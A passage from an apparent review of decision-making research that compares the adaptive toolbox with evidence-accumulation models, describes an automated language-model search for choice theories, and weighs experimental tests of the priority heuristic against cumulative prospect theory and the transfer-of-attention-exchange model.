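This method answers the critique for any fully specified toolbox. But a researcher can still propose a new toolbox after the old one loses, and the method estimates how often people use each rule without predicting which rule they will use on which problem. The result also depends on the prior p(θ). In one simulated data set, a prior that favored the less-used rule turned support for the toolbox into evidence against it by a factor of 3.

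### One process with an adjustable threshold

A more radical response is to replace the separate rules with a single *evidence accumulation* model. In this model, a person looks at cues one at a time, adds up the evidence for each option, and stops when one option's total passes a threshold. People can adapt to a task by moving the threshold, so psychologists call the model an "adjustable spanner", in contrast to the toolbox.

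A common measure of a cue's evidence is the logarithm of its odds of being right, ln(v / (1 − v)), where v is the cue's validity. Cues with validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 then score 2.20, 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. Suppose the best cue favors company A and the other three favor company B. A person with a threshold of 2 stops after the first cue and picks A, as take-the-best would. A person with a threshold of 3 goes through all four cues without reaching it. The running total for A falls from 2.20 to 0.81, −0.04 and finally −0.44, so the person picks B, as weighted addition would.

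Any threshold below 0.41 always gives the same search and choice as take-the-best, and a high enough threshold makes the person look at everything. The two theories differ at intermediate thresholds. For example, if the companies tie on the best cue and the second cue favors A, a person using take-the-best stops there, while a person with a threshold of 2 has reached only 1.39 and keeps looking.

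*Toolbox or adjustable spanner?* (2016) reports three experiments on this difference. Participants saw some cues and could uncover others, which let the experimenters control how much evidence people had when they decided whether to keep looking. For most participants, an evidence threshold accounted well for when they stopped. A threshold would also explain why some people in the stock market games looked past the first useful cue.

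*Empirical comparison of the adjustable spanner and the adaptive toolbox models* (2019) found the opposite in two experiments that showed people all the cues at once. The toolbox predicted choices better, both in the data used for fitting and out of sample. In the paper's simulations, the two models predicted different choices in only a small subset of cases. I would give the 2016 result more weight on how people search, because the models make clearly different predictions about when people stop searching. But that result doesn't settle how people decide when they can already see all the cues.

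*Parallel constraint satisfaction* models also use a single process, but they don't search step by step. They represent cues and options as connected nodes in a network. Each cue strengthens the option it favors, the options suppress each other, and activation spreads back and forth until the network settles. The person then chooses the option with the higher activation. *What is adaptive about adaptive decision making?* (2014) fully specified such a model so that it could be tested against a multi-strategy account on several measures at once.

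This idea would explain why distracted people could still combine cues easily in Bröder's game, since the network combines them without deliberate arithmetic. It fits less well with the memory experiments, where people took longer when take-the-best required them to retrieve more cues. People may well use different processes for cues in front of them and cues they have to recall.

### Theories from an automated search

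Psychologists devised all of these models. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (June 2026), Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues used language models to look for better ones. Their system, AutoCog, starts with two theories written as computer programs. Language-model agents design an experiment for which the two theories predict different choices, recruit people online, compare the results with each theory's simulated choices, rewrite the weaker theory, and repeat the cycle. The researchers also tested AutoCog on simulated people who used take-the-best, tallying or weighted addition, leaving that rule out of the starting pair. The system found a rule that made nearly the same choices, but it performed worse as they added noise.

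With real people, the task was to pick the better of two products from the ratings of several experts, whose accuracy participants could see. In the first run, the ratings were yes-or-no, and AutoCog began with take-the-best and weighted addition. After ten experiments with 25 people each, the best theory was a weighted sum in which a cue's weight is its validity raised to a power k:

weight = vᵏ

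If each cue's weight is its validity raised to the power k, then k = 0 makes all weights equal, which gives tallying, and k = 1 gives weighted addition. As k grows, the best cues dominate and the rule approaches take-the-best. For validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, k = 5 makes the weights noncompensatory, because 0.9⁵ = 0.590 while the other three weights add up to 0.574. People can have different values of k, so one adjustable number can replace three separate rules.

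The researchers tested the theory on an older experiment that AutoCog hadn't used. They measured error as the squared difference between the predicted and actual share of choices, averaged over 24 pairs. Being off by 20 percentage points on every pair would give an error of 0.04. The power rule had an error of 0.038, compared with 0.054 for weighted addition, 0.076 for take-the-best and 0.078 for tallying. With so few pairs, the power rule's lead over weighted addition is uncertain.

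The other theory left at the end of the run was a toolbox, in which people switch at random between take-the-best and a version of weighted addition. On the ten experiments from the run, its error was 0.048, compared with 0.010 for the power rule. This gap is weaker evidence against the toolbox than it looks, because AutoCog draws parameters from a preset range instead of fitting them to people. It therefore never adjusted how often the simulated people used each rule to suit a particular experiment, as a learning model would.

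The second run used graded ratings, such as 4 out of 5, and started with take-the-best and tallying. AutoCog replaced both with a weighted sum in which each extra point of rating counts for less than the one before, much like the curved utility functions in economics. Error on the run's ten experiments fell from an average of 0.138 for the starting rules to 0.018. The starting rules were weak baselines for this run because they ignore how much better one rating is than another.

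A preregistered follow-up with new participants was a fairer test because it included ordinary weighted addition. On pairs where the new theory and weighted addition disagreed, people's choices matched the new theory more often, by 26 percentage points. They also preferred a one-point advantage at the low end of the scale (1 against 0) to an equal one at the high end (5 against 4) in 58% of choices. The theory's third prediction was that the same differences would matter less when all the ratings were higher, but that effect was only 3 points, and its 95% confidence interval included zero.

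In September, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, ran the same kind of search using simulated choices instead of human ones. The choices came from Centaur, a language model trained on data from 160 psychology experiments to imitate human participants. The researchers then tested the resulting theories on the ten human experiments with graded ratings. The better theory had an error of 0.021, compared with 0.110 for take-the-best and 0.161 for tallying. The theories that AutoCog had developed from those ten experiments did only slightly better, at 0.018. The comparison leaves out ordinary weighted addition, so the improvement over the strongest old rule is probably much smaller than the improvement over take-the-best or tallying.

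This theory keeps part of take-the-best. A person checks cues in order of validity and may stop at one, depending on how much the options differ on that cue compared with the other cues. If no cue ends the search, the person takes the option with the higher weighted sum. One could call this a toolbox with two rules or a single process with an adjustable stopping point. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) warns that automated searches can produce different programs that behave identically, and researchers can't tell those programs apart by predicting choices better.

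## The priority heuristic against prospect theory on 260 choice problems

In 2006 Brandstätter and colleagues extended the case for heuristics from factual questions to gambles. Their priority heuristic, a lexicographic rule with no adjustable parameters, predicted the majority choice in 87% of 260 published problems, compared with 77% for cumulative prospect theory (CPT). The importance of that lead depends largely on where CPT's parameters came from.

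### The rule

Suppose two gambles offer only gains, and each has at most two outcomes. A person using the priority heuristic compares them in this order:

1. *Minimum gain.* Compare the smallest amount each gamble can pay. If the two amounts differ by at least a tenth of the largest amount either gamble can pay, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. *Probability of the minimum gain.* Otherwise, compare the chances of getting those smallest amounts. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
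3. *Maximum gain.* Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize, however small the difference.

The person also rounds the threshold in step 1 to the nearest *prominent number*, meaning a power of ten or its half or double (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on). If the top prize is $190, a tenth of it is $19, which rounds to a threshold of $20. In *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks*, Fisher, Larue and Schmidt (2025) leave out the rounding and say that this hardly changes the predictions.

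For losses, the person compares the *smallest* loss each gamble could bring, then the probability of that loss (higher is better), and then the largest loss (lower is better). The rule starts with the worst outcome for gains and the best outcome for losses. This explains why most law students who played a plaintiff took a $200,000 settlement over a 50% chance of winning $400,000, while most who played the defendant chose a 50% chance of losing $400,000 over paying $200,000. In both roles, the first comparison is between $200,000 and nothing, a difference well over the $50,000 threshold.

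If a gamble mixes gains and losses, the rule again starts with the worst outcome, and the threshold is a tenth of the largest amount, whether a gain or a loss. Brandstätter and colleagues tested this version on only 12 problems, and it predicted the majority choice in all of them.

For gambles with more than two outcomes, the heuristic adds a fourth step, which compares the probabilities of the maximum gains. Step 3 then also has a threshold, again a tenth of the largest amount. The heuristic ignores all outcomes between the minimum and the maximum.

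The order of the heuristic's steps came partly from earlier research, which suggested that outcomes matter more to people than probabilities and that people try to avoid the worst outcome. To find out what comes second, Brandstätter and colleagues gave 41 students in Linz, Austria, four choices in which either gamble could pay nothing. One was between a 50% chance of €500 and a 10% chance of €2,500. On average, 81% took the gamble with the better chance of winning, so the researchers put probability second. The experiment helps to choose among lexicographic rules, but it isn't evidence against utility models, because the gambles in each pair had nearly equal expected values and a risk-averse utility maximizer would also have taken the one more likely to win.

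The researchers took the one-tenth thresholds from the base-ten number system and called the threshold for gains a first, crude estimate.

### Allais and the certainty effect

Allais's two choices, described earlier, contradict expected utility. Kahneman and Tversky found a simpler contradiction, the *certainty effect*. They offered people a choice between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, and then between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Dividing both chances by four can't change which option has the higher expected utility, but most people switched.

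| Choice | Minimum gains | Chances of the minimum | Maximum gains | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million for sure, or 10% chance of 500 million, 89% of 100 million, 1% of nothing | 100 million and 0 (threshold 50 million): stop | | | Sure thing |
| 11% chance of 100 million, or 10% chance of 500 million | 0 and 0 | 89% and 90% | 100 million and 500 million | 500 million gamble |
| 3,000 for sure, or 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,000 and 0 (threshold 500): stop | | | Sure thing |
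| 25% chance of 3,000, or 20% chance of 4,000 | 0 and 0 | 75% and 80% | 3,000 and 4,000 | 4,000 gamble |

All four predictions match the majority choice. In the certainty-effect problems, 80% of people chose the sure 3,000 in one problem and 65% chose the 20% chance of 4,000 in the other. The heuristic predicts each choice separately, while expected utility only rules out some combinations of choices.

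The rule also accounts for the appeal of long shots. Someone might be offered $5 or a 5% chance of $100. The minimums, $5 and $0, differ by less than the $10 threshold. The chances of the minimum, 100% and 95%, are also too close, so the rule picks the gamble for its $100 prize. *One-reason decision-making* (Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer, 2008) shows more generally that when the choice is between a single-prize gamble and its expected value in cash, the rule picks the gamble if the chance of winning is below 10% and the cash if it is above. The pattern reverses for losses. CPT produces the same pattern only with its probability-weighting curve.

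The heuristic can even produce cycles, choosing gamble A over B, B over C, and C over A. No model that gives each gamble a fixed score can do this. In 1969 Tversky used five gambles ranging from a 29% chance of $5.00 to a 46% chance of $4.00. Neighboring gambles differ by at most 5 percentage points, so the heuristic picks the larger prize. The first and last gambles differ by 17 points, so it picks the better chance. Tversky's participants chose the larger prize in 65% to 75% of choices between neighbors, but they chose the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one 63% of the time. Later experiments found little evidence of such cycles, according to psychologist Michael Birnbaum's *Testing theories of risky decision making via critical tests*.

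### The four contests

Explaining a few famous anomalies is not a hard test for a rule devised decades after researchers found them. Brandstätter and colleagues therefore collected four larger sets of problems from other people's studies:

- *Simple gambles.* These 14 problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper have similar expected values and include the certainty effect.
- *Five-outcome gambles.* Lola Lopes and Gregg Oden built 90 pairs from six differently shaped lotteries. Expected values within a pair were equal or similar, and half the pairs involved losses.
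- *Gambles against sure amounts.* The 56 problems come from the certainty equivalents in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study. For example, people valued a 90% chance of $100, otherwise $50, at $83. That is less than its expected value of $95, so the researchers counted them as choosing $95 for sure over the gamble.
- *Random gambles.* Ido Erev and colleagues drew prizes and probabilities at random for 100 pairs, such as a 49% chance of 77 points or a 17% chance of 98. Nearly all the minimums were zero, so the heuristic could rarely use its first step.

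CPT was one of three utility models in the contests. *Security-potential/aspiration theory* has six parameters and combines a weighted sum with the chance of reaching a target amount. Birnbaum's *transfer-of-attention-exchange* model has three parameters and averages the utilities of the outcomes, weighting each by its probability and rank. To avoid rewarding overfitting, the researchers gave each model parameters estimated from a different set of problems. The table shows the share of majority choices each model predicted.

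| Problems | Number | Priority heuristic | CPT, borrowed parameters | Security-potential/aspiration | Transfer-of-attention-exchange | CPT, fitted to these problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gambles | 14 | 100% | 50%, 64%, 71% | 36% | 71% | |
| Five-outcome gambles | 90 | 87% | 67%, 87% | | 63% | 87% |
| Gambles against sure amounts | 56 | 89% | 75%, 80% | 73% | | 91% |
| Random gambles | 100 | 85% | 75%, 89% | 88% | 74% | 99% |
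| Overall | 260 | 87% | 77% | 79% | 69% | |

Each row gives two or three scores for CPT, one for each borrowed parameter set. The two blanks for the other utility models are for the problems used to estimate their parameters, so their overall scores cover only 170 and 204 problems. The heuristic's score on those same problems is also about 87%. It scored higher in 12 of the 15 individual comparisons, tied in one, and scored lower in two, both on the random gambles.

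The comparison also included ten older heuristics, most of which did no better than chance. *Minimax*, which always takes the gamble with the higher minimum, predicted 49% of the choices. The priority heuristic also compares the minimums first, but it goes on to another comparison when the difference is small, which accounts for much of its advantage. These further comparisons also mean that it sometimes uses most of the available information. It ignored 78% of the information in the five-outcome gambles but only 15% in the random ones.

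### Borrowed parameters

The three parameter sets describe very different people. Tversky and Kahneman's exponent for gains was 0.88, so doubling a prize raises its value by 84%. The Lopes and Oden problems gave an exponent of 0.55 and the random gambles 0.33, so doubling a prize raises its value by only 46% or 26%. The source of the parameters affected predictions more than the choice of theory did. CPT with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters and CPT with the random-gamble parameters made the same prediction on just 60% of problems. CPT and the transfer-of-attention-exchange model agreed on 96% when both used parameters from Tversky and Kahneman's data.

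A small change in one parameter can determine whether CPT predicts a choice correctly. In one of the 14 simple problems, 86% of people preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000. With the 1992 parameters, CPT scores the first gamble at about 817 and the second at about 835, so it narrowly predicts the wrong choice. Lowering the exponent from 0.88 to 0.80 changes the scores to about 430 and 416, which makes the prediction correct. The heuristic predicts the majority choice at step 2, because the chance of winning nothing is 10% in the first gamble and 55% in the second.

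Across the three sets for which fitted parameters exist, CPT matched about 93% of majority choices when fitted to the same problems and about 78% with parameters fitted to other problems. The priority heuristic matched 87%. CPT's higher score measures fit rather than prediction, a distinction that Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig stress in *Postscript*, their 2008 reply to critics.

Scoring CPT with borrowed parameters is a severe test, because one set of numbers must carry over to different people, different kinds of gambles and different ways of asking. The heuristic met the same requirement, using one-tenth thresholds for prizes of a few cents and for prizes in the thousands, which counts in its favor. Still, CPT's average depends on which parameters were available. Taking its better borrowed score in each contest raises its total to about 85%, although nobody could have known beforehand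 which set to borrow. The 87% for five-outcome gambles covers only the gains.

Birnbaum objects that the priority heuristic's inventors tested it on the data they had used to create it. They say they derived its order and thresholds from other research, and that three of the four sets of problems came from researchers testing rival theories. Both points can be true, since the 1979 problems were already among the best known in the field when they proposed the heuristic. Its perfect score on those 14 problems is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The objection applies less to the random gambles, where the heuristic scored 85%, between CPT's two scores.

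The contests also included few problems on which the heuristic and its closest rival, CPT, predicted different choices. With the parameters from the random gambles, CPT made the same prediction as the heuristic on 89% of the problems it could be applied to. Linear rules and take-the-best mostly agree in a similar way.

### Close calls and easy choices

The heuristic also fails badly on one type of problem found among the random gambles. One pair offered a 74% chance of 88 or an 86% chance of 19. The chances of winning nothing are 26% and 14%, a difference of 12 points, so the heuristic stops at step 2 and picks the gamble for 19. Most people chose the gamble for 88, which has an expected value of about 65, four times that of the other.

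To see how general this was, Brandstätter and colleagues used 450 problems that Barbara Mellers and colleagues had published in 1992. Expected values varied widely across the problems, and every gamble had a minimum outcome of zero. Brandstätter's team divided the larger expected value in each pair by the smaller and sorted the problems into four equal groups by this ratio.

| Average ratio of expected values | Result |
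|---|---|
| 1.0 | Priority heuristic ahead of every rival by 16 to 40 percentage points |
| 1.8 | Priority heuristic still ahead of the three utility models above |
| 2.6 | Those utility models ahead |
| 5.8 | Priority heuristic only slightly above 50% |

The priority heuristic predicted hard choices best, those where the ratio between the options' expected values was below about 2. Above that ratio, choices were easier, and expected value predicted them about as well as the best of the more elaborate models. Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer add these problems to the original 260 and conclude that theories with curved probability weights may be unnecessary, since neither the heuristic nor expected value transforms money or probabilities.

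That conclusion requires people to be able to tell the two kinds of choice apart. They could estimate the expected values, but that would involve the trade-offs that the heuristic is supposed to avoid. Brandstätter and colleagues suggest that people might look for one difference that is much larger than the others. In the example above, 88 against 19 stands out more than 74% against 86%. This is plausible, but they don't say how much larger the difference has to be.

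In their postscript, Brandstätter and colleagues say that people first look for a solution without conflict and use the priority heuristic only if that fails. Birnbaum (2008), in *New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic*, describes a version of this first step that uses the heuristic's own thresholds. That version would not help with the 88 and the 19, because the prizes differ by far more than a tenth and the chances by more than 10 points, in opposite directions. The conflict remains, so the heuristic still makes the wrong prediction.

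Researchers also took the ratio of 2 from the data, so the combined theory is less free of parameters than the heuristic alone. The ratio at least sets a clear boundary that others can test, and Birnbaum reports failures inside it as well.

### Do more steps take longer?

The priority heuristic predicts that people decide faster when the options' minimums differ a lot, because they can stop after one comparison. A utility model that uses all the information gives no reason to expect this. Brandstätter and colleagues tested the prediction with 121 students, who each made 40 choices on a computer. The heuristic stops after the first step in some of the problems and needs three steps in others.

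| Type of problem | Median time, one step | Median time, three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes | 9.3 seconds | 10.1 seconds |
| Five outcomes | 10.3 seconds | 11.8 seconds |
| Gains | 9.3 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
| Losses | 10.2 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
| Similar expected values | 9.8 seconds | 11.1 seconds |
| Dissimilar expected values | 9.7 seconds | 10.1 seconds |

The rows show the same choices divided in three ways. Every difference is in the predicted direction, but the differences for losses and for dissimilar expected values are not statistically significant (p = 0.086 and 0.085).

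The differences in response time are some evidence that the heuristic describes a process, but people may simply take longer over close calls, whatever method they use. The problems that need three steps tend to be close calls. In the five-outcome contest, the average share choosing the favored gamble was 75% when the heuristic stops after one step, 66% after two and 54% after three. The heuristic's inventors had predicted that ordering because they assumed that earlier decisions are more clear-cut. An evidence-accumulation model would also predict that close calls take longer and divide people more evenly.

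### Majorities are not individuals

All the contest scores count majority choices. If 55% of people take a gamble, a model that predicts this choice gets the same full credit as if 95% had taken it. The heuristic makes one prediction for everybody, so even when it predicts the majority choice, it is wrong about everyone in the minority. The shares of 75%, 66% and 54% average about 67% across the 90 five-outcome problems, so the heuristic can have matched at most about two-thirds of the individual choices in that contest, although it predicted 87% of the majorities.

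Majority choices can also form a cycle when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose one person ranks three gambles A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The priority heuristic predicts this kind of cycle, but correctly predicting one in majority choices is weak evidence that any individual uses the heuristic.

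Brandstätter and colleagues acknowledge that people differ and suggest that some may look at the maximum gain first or use other thresholds. They left these differences out because they had no independent way to measure them. CPT can represent individual differences by giving each person separate parameters, but the contests used one set of parameters for everybody, estimated from other groups of people or from the same majority choices CPT was then tested on. Birnbaum says the ranking reverses when researchers estimate the parameters. A fair check would cross-validate CPT on each person's own choices.

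## Experiments that test the priority heuristic's assumptions

The scores in the 260-problem contest depend on which problems the researchers included and where the utility models' parameters came from. A stricter test checks for a property that people's choices must have if they use a certain kind of rule, whatever its parameter values. If their choices repeatedly lack the property, the whole family of rules is wrong about them, and adjusting the parameters can't help. But this doesn't prove that a rival model is right, since several rivals may have predicted the same result.

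### What any rule of this kind must predict

Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, ran such tests on the whole family of lexicographic rules with thresholds. The priority heuristic belongs to this family, and other members use a different order or different thresholds. The tests concern four predictions:

- *Priority dominance.* Once a difference on the top-priority attribute decides a choice, no change in the other attributes can reverse it.
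- *No attribute integration.* If two changes are each too small to reverse a choice, making both of them can't reverse it either.
- *No attribute interaction.* If two gambles have the same value on an attribute, changing that value equally in both can't reverse the choice.
- *Predicted intransitivity.* For certain sets of gambles, people will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

CPT and the transfer-of-attention-exchange model (TAX) disagree with all four. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise a smaller amount y, TAX gives the value

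(a · x + b · y) / (a + b), with a = ⅔ · p^0.7 and b = (1 − p)^0.7 + ⅓ · p^0.7

TAX moves a third of the better prize's weight to the worse one, so in a coin flip the better prize gets one third of the total weight and the worse prize gets two thirds. Birnbaum took these numbers from earlier studies, so neither TAX nor the heuristic was fitted to the new choices.

To test priority dominance, Birnbaum gave 238 students a choice between a 10% chance of $100, otherwise nothing, and a 10% chance of $98, otherwise $20. They also chose between a 99% chance of $100, otherwise nothing, and a 10% chance of $22, otherwise $20. In both pairs, the worst outcomes differ by $20, more than the heuristic's $10 threshold, so the heuristic predicts that people will choose the gamble with the $20 minimum. Students chose that gamble 88% of the time in the first pair but only 18% in the second. People reversed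 their choices in the same way when Birnbaum held the difference in probabilities or in top prizes constant.

Each student answered eight such questions twice. For 96 students, all 16 answers matched the predictions of TAX, and for four they matched those of the priority heuristic. Birnbaum also worked out what the heuristic would predict with every order of attributes and every relevant range of thresholds, 480 combinations in all. Only 15 students consistently matched any of these predictions.

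We can't infer from these counts how often the heuristic fails in general, because Birnbaum used TAX to find gambles on which the models disagree. Some of the choices were also very easy. The 99% chance of $100 has an expected value about five times that of the alternative, and the heuristic is meant to apply only when that ratio is at most two.

### Small changes that add up

The test of attribute integration changes the chance of the better prize and the size of the worse one, separately and together. The CPT predictions below use Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters.

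| Risky gamble | Safe gamble | Chose safe | Priority heuristic | CPT and TAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of $100, otherwise $50 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $50 | 11% | Risky | Risky |
| 10% chance of $100, otherwise $50 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $50 | 33% | Safe | Risky |
| 90% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $10 | 22% | Safe | Risky |
| 10% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $10 | 79% | Safe | Safe |

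Most people choose the safe gamble only when both the chance of $100 and the worst outcomes are lowered. Of the 242 participants, 99 gave exactly the four answers that CPT and TAX predict, and eight gave the four that the priority heuristic predicts.

Even if people switched among the lexicographic rules in this family from one choice to the next, that would not explain these results. Every rule in the family that picks the safe gamble in the last row also picks it in the second or third row. Under any mixture of these rules, the share choosing the safe gamble in the last row could therefore be at most 33% + 22% = 55%, but the actual share was 79%.

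The second row is a problem for the heuristic even if it applies only when expected values are close, as its inventors say. The expected values here are $55 and $50.50, and two-thirds of people took the gamble that the heuristic rejects.

### When both gambles have the same odds

To test for attribute interaction, Birnbaum asked 153 students to choose between a risky gamble that pays $95 or $5 and a safe one that pays $55 or $20. Both gambles had the same chance of paying their higher prize, and that chance varied between questions. The heuristic predicts the safe gamble every time, because $20 exceeds $5 by more than the $10 threshold. The table compares the students' choices with the sure amounts at which CPT (again with the 1992 parameters) and TAX value each gamble.

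| Chance of the higher prize | Chose safe | CPT: risky, safe | TAX: risky, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | $9, $22 | $7, $21 |
| 10% | 71% | $19, $26 | $16, $24 |
| 50% | 49% | $40, $34 | $35, $32 |
| 90% | 22% | $67, $45 | $54, $39 |
| 99% | 17% | $86, $52 | $63, $42 |

Both utility models predict a switch from safe to risky somewhere between 10% and 50%, and the students' preferences shifted in the same direction. No lexicographic rule with fixed thresholds allows this shift, whatever order it compares the attributes in. Expected values differ by a factor of less than two in the last four rows, so these choices are within the heuristic's claimed range.

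Intransitivity is the one test that could have refuted the utility models, because they can't produce cycles. An earlier experiment by Birnbaum and a colleague used three coin flips, paying $100 or $20, $60 or $27, and $45 or $34. The heuristic predicts that people will choose the first over the second and the second over the third, because the minimums differ by only $7, which is too little to decide the choice, so the higher top prize does. It predicts that they will choose the third over the first, because those minimums differ by $14, which is enough. Only one of 260 people chose in this cycle. With gambles like those Tversky used in 1969, the highest rate of people repeating the predicted cycle that Birnbaum and another colleague found was 14 of 361.

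### The 2008 reply

Brandstätter and colleagues answered an earlier round of these criticisms in 2008. They mainly argue that the heuristic shouldn't have to explain every choice, since people use it only when they find no conflict-free solution. They add that utility theorists face a similar task, because CPT and TAX allow a huge number of parameter combinations and their supporters rarely specify in advance which ones apply in which situation.

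This defense deals with the 99% chance of $100, which most people would take without much thought, but not with the close choices above. In the $95-or-$5 problems, one gamble has a clearly better minimum and the other a clearly better maximum, so people have no conflict-free solution to find first.

The heuristic's inventors also added exceptions as its predictions failed. According to Birnbaum, they retested some older choice problems with similar expected values, and the heuristic predicted fewer than half of the majority choices. They then suggested that people use a "toting up" heuristic when two outcomes are equally likely.

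### A test that CPT also fails

Birnbaum designed a further experiment to avoid all of these exceptions. One set of gambles was:

| Gamble | Outcomes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| R | 60% chance of $92, 10% of $90, 30% of $7 | $66.30 |
| S | 80% chance of $66, 10% of $8, 10% of $7 | $54.30 |
| R′ | 70% chance of $92, 20% of $8, 10% of $7 | $66.70 |
| S′ | 70% chance of $66, 10% of $63, 20% of $7 | $53.90 |

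People chose between R and S, and separately between R′ and S′. The minimum is always $7, so the heuristic compares the chances of getting it and picks S over R and R′ over S′. CPT with the 1992 parameters picks R and R′. Other parameters can change its choices, but no version of CPT is consistent with preferring both R to S and S′ to R′. R′ is better than R because it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount, and S′ is worse than S in the same sense. Anyone who prefers R to S should therefore prefer R′ to S′ even more strongly.

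TAX predicts the forbidden combination, R and S′. Its weights grow more slowly than probabilities, so a prize counts for more when it is split into two outcomes. Before any weight moves between outcomes, R's two top prizes have a combined weight of 0.6^0.7 + 0.1^0.7 ≈ 0.90, while the single 70% chance in R′ has a weight of 0.7^0.7 ≈ 0.78.

The 167 participants made each choice twice, which let Birnbaum estimate how often they chose by mistake. A person who errs with probability e on each choice gives two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e). In the choice between R and S, 32 people changed their answer, which implies an error rate of about 11%. After correcting for errors, an estimated 62% of people preferred R and S′, 29% preferred R and R′, and 5% preferred S and R′, the combination the heuristic predicts. In three other sets of gambles, an estimated 36% to 44% of people had the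 preferences TAX predicts, and at most 13% had those the heuristic predicts.

So this experiment counts against both the priority heuristic and CPT. It supports a utility model, but not the one most economists and psychologists use.

### Do the ignored reasons matter?

Psychologists other than Birnbaum, who had favored TAX for years, reached similar conclusions about the heuristic. Hilbig (2008), in *One-reason decision making in risky choice?*, generated gambles at random and kept only pairs in which neither gamble was better in every respect and the expected values differed by at most a factor of two. One pair offered a choice between a 40% chance of 4,000 (otherwise 1,200) and a 50% chance of 3,150 (otherwise 950). The heuristic picks the second gamble because its chance of the minimum is 10 percentage points lower, even though the first has a higher minimum, maximum and expected value.

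If people base a choice on one reason, it shouldn't matter whether the other three reasons favor the same option. Hilbig gave 41 participants 36 pairs of gambles and sorted the results by how many of the other reasons supported the option the heuristic predicts.

| Other reasons on the heuristic's side | Choices matching the heuristic | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 9.1 seconds |
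| One | 39% | 9.9 seconds |
| Two | 96% | 8.1 seconds |
| Three | 96% | 7.7 seconds |

The heuristic matched 63% of choices overall, but only 19% when no other reason supported its prediction. People also took longest to choose when the reasons were evenly divided, as one would expect if they were weighing the reasons against each other.

Hilbig then let the order of attributes vary from person to person. The original order was the best fit for only one of the 41 participants. Even with the best order for each person, the rule's predictions matched between 27% of choices, when no other reason supported the prediction, and 96%, when all three reasons did. Hilbig kept the thresholds fixed, so a rule with personal thresholds might do better, but it would have to account for this very large gap.

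Fiedler (2010), in *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, varied the heuristic's reasons independently. Fifty students each made 32 choices between imaginary bets on horses. In each pair, the risky bet had a higher top prize and a lower minimum than the safe bet. Fiedler set the difference between the minimums to either 1/7 of the top prize, which is enough for the heuristic to stop and choose the safe bet, or 1/14, which isn't enough, so the heuristic continues and always chooses the risky bet. The table shows how often people chose the risky bet.

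| Difference between minimums | Chances of the minimum differ by about 5 points | Differ by about 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1/7 of the top prize (heuristic predicts safe) | 61% | 88% |
| 1/14 of the top prize (heuristic predicts risky) | 72% | 88% |

The difference between the bets' minimum payoffs had some effect on choices when the probabilities were close and almost none when they were far apart. Under a lexicographic rule that starts with the minimum, by contrast, probabilities should matter only when the minimums are close. In one pair, 96% of people chose a 55% chance of 63 (otherwise 25) over a 15% chance of 46 (otherwise 34). The priority heuristic picks the second bet, because the minimums differ enough for it to decide on them alone.

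Overall, the heuristic matched 52.6% of choices, hardly better than a coin flip. The figure was 52.9% for pairs with expected values within 20% of each other, so the easier choices, between more unequal expected values, don't explain the failure. Fiedler also objects to limiting tests to pairs with similar expected values. In those pairs, an advantage on one attribute always comes with a disadvantage of similar size on another, so the tests can't show whether people would continue to ignore a disadvantage as it became very large.

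### Watching people look up the numbers

The priority heuristic also predicts where people look. A person who uses it compares the two minimums, then perhaps the two probabilities. Someone who calculates an expected value moves between each amount and its probability. Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen tested this in 2008 by hiding the numbers behind boxes on a screen and recording which boxes people opened. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, 2013) counts 11 of its 28 comparisons in the heuristic's favor, three against it and 14 without a significant result. One of the three, which both sides considered the most important comparison, concerned moves between an amount and its probability.

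Brandstätter and colleagues replied that people have to read the numbers before they can compare them. They assumed that people first open all eight boxes, one gamble after the other, which takes seven moves, four of them between an amount and its probability. Someone who uses the heuristic and stops after comparing the minimums makes one more move, so amount-probability moves make up 4/8 of the total. A utility model requires people to go through all the boxes again, which makes the share 8/14.

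| Share of moves between an amount and its probability | Choosing only | Reading and choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic, one comparison | 0% | 50% |
| Heuristic, two comparisons | 33% | 50% |
| Heuristic, three comparisons | 20% | 42% |
| Utility model | 57% | 57% |

A reading phase is plausible, and many other theories of choice include one, but it makes the heuristic much harder to test. Where the heuristic needs one comparison, adding the reading phase reduces the gap between its prediction and the utility model's from 57 points to seven.

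Pachur and colleagues, who include the heuristic's three inventors, tested these revised predictions on 40 students and 24 close calls. Between 35% and 38% of the moves went from an amount to its probability, which is fewer than either model predicts but closer to the heuristic's prediction. Another 23% to 26% went between the same attribute of the two gambles, where the heuristic predicts 25% to 33% and the utility model predicts 14%. The heuristic also correctly predicted 62.6% of individual choices, slightly more than the 58.9% predicted by CPT with borrowed parameters.

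Other results from the same experiment went against the heuristic. The heuristic predicts that people will open more boxes when it requires more comparisons, but they opened an average of 13.2 boxes when it required one comparison and 11.9 when it required three. They also looked at the maximum amounts more often than the minimums, which neither model predicts. Pachur and colleagues found that people tended to return to amounts that differed a lot between the gambles, perhaps because two similar numbers are easier to remember. If so, how often someone looks at a number is a poor measure of its importance to the choice.

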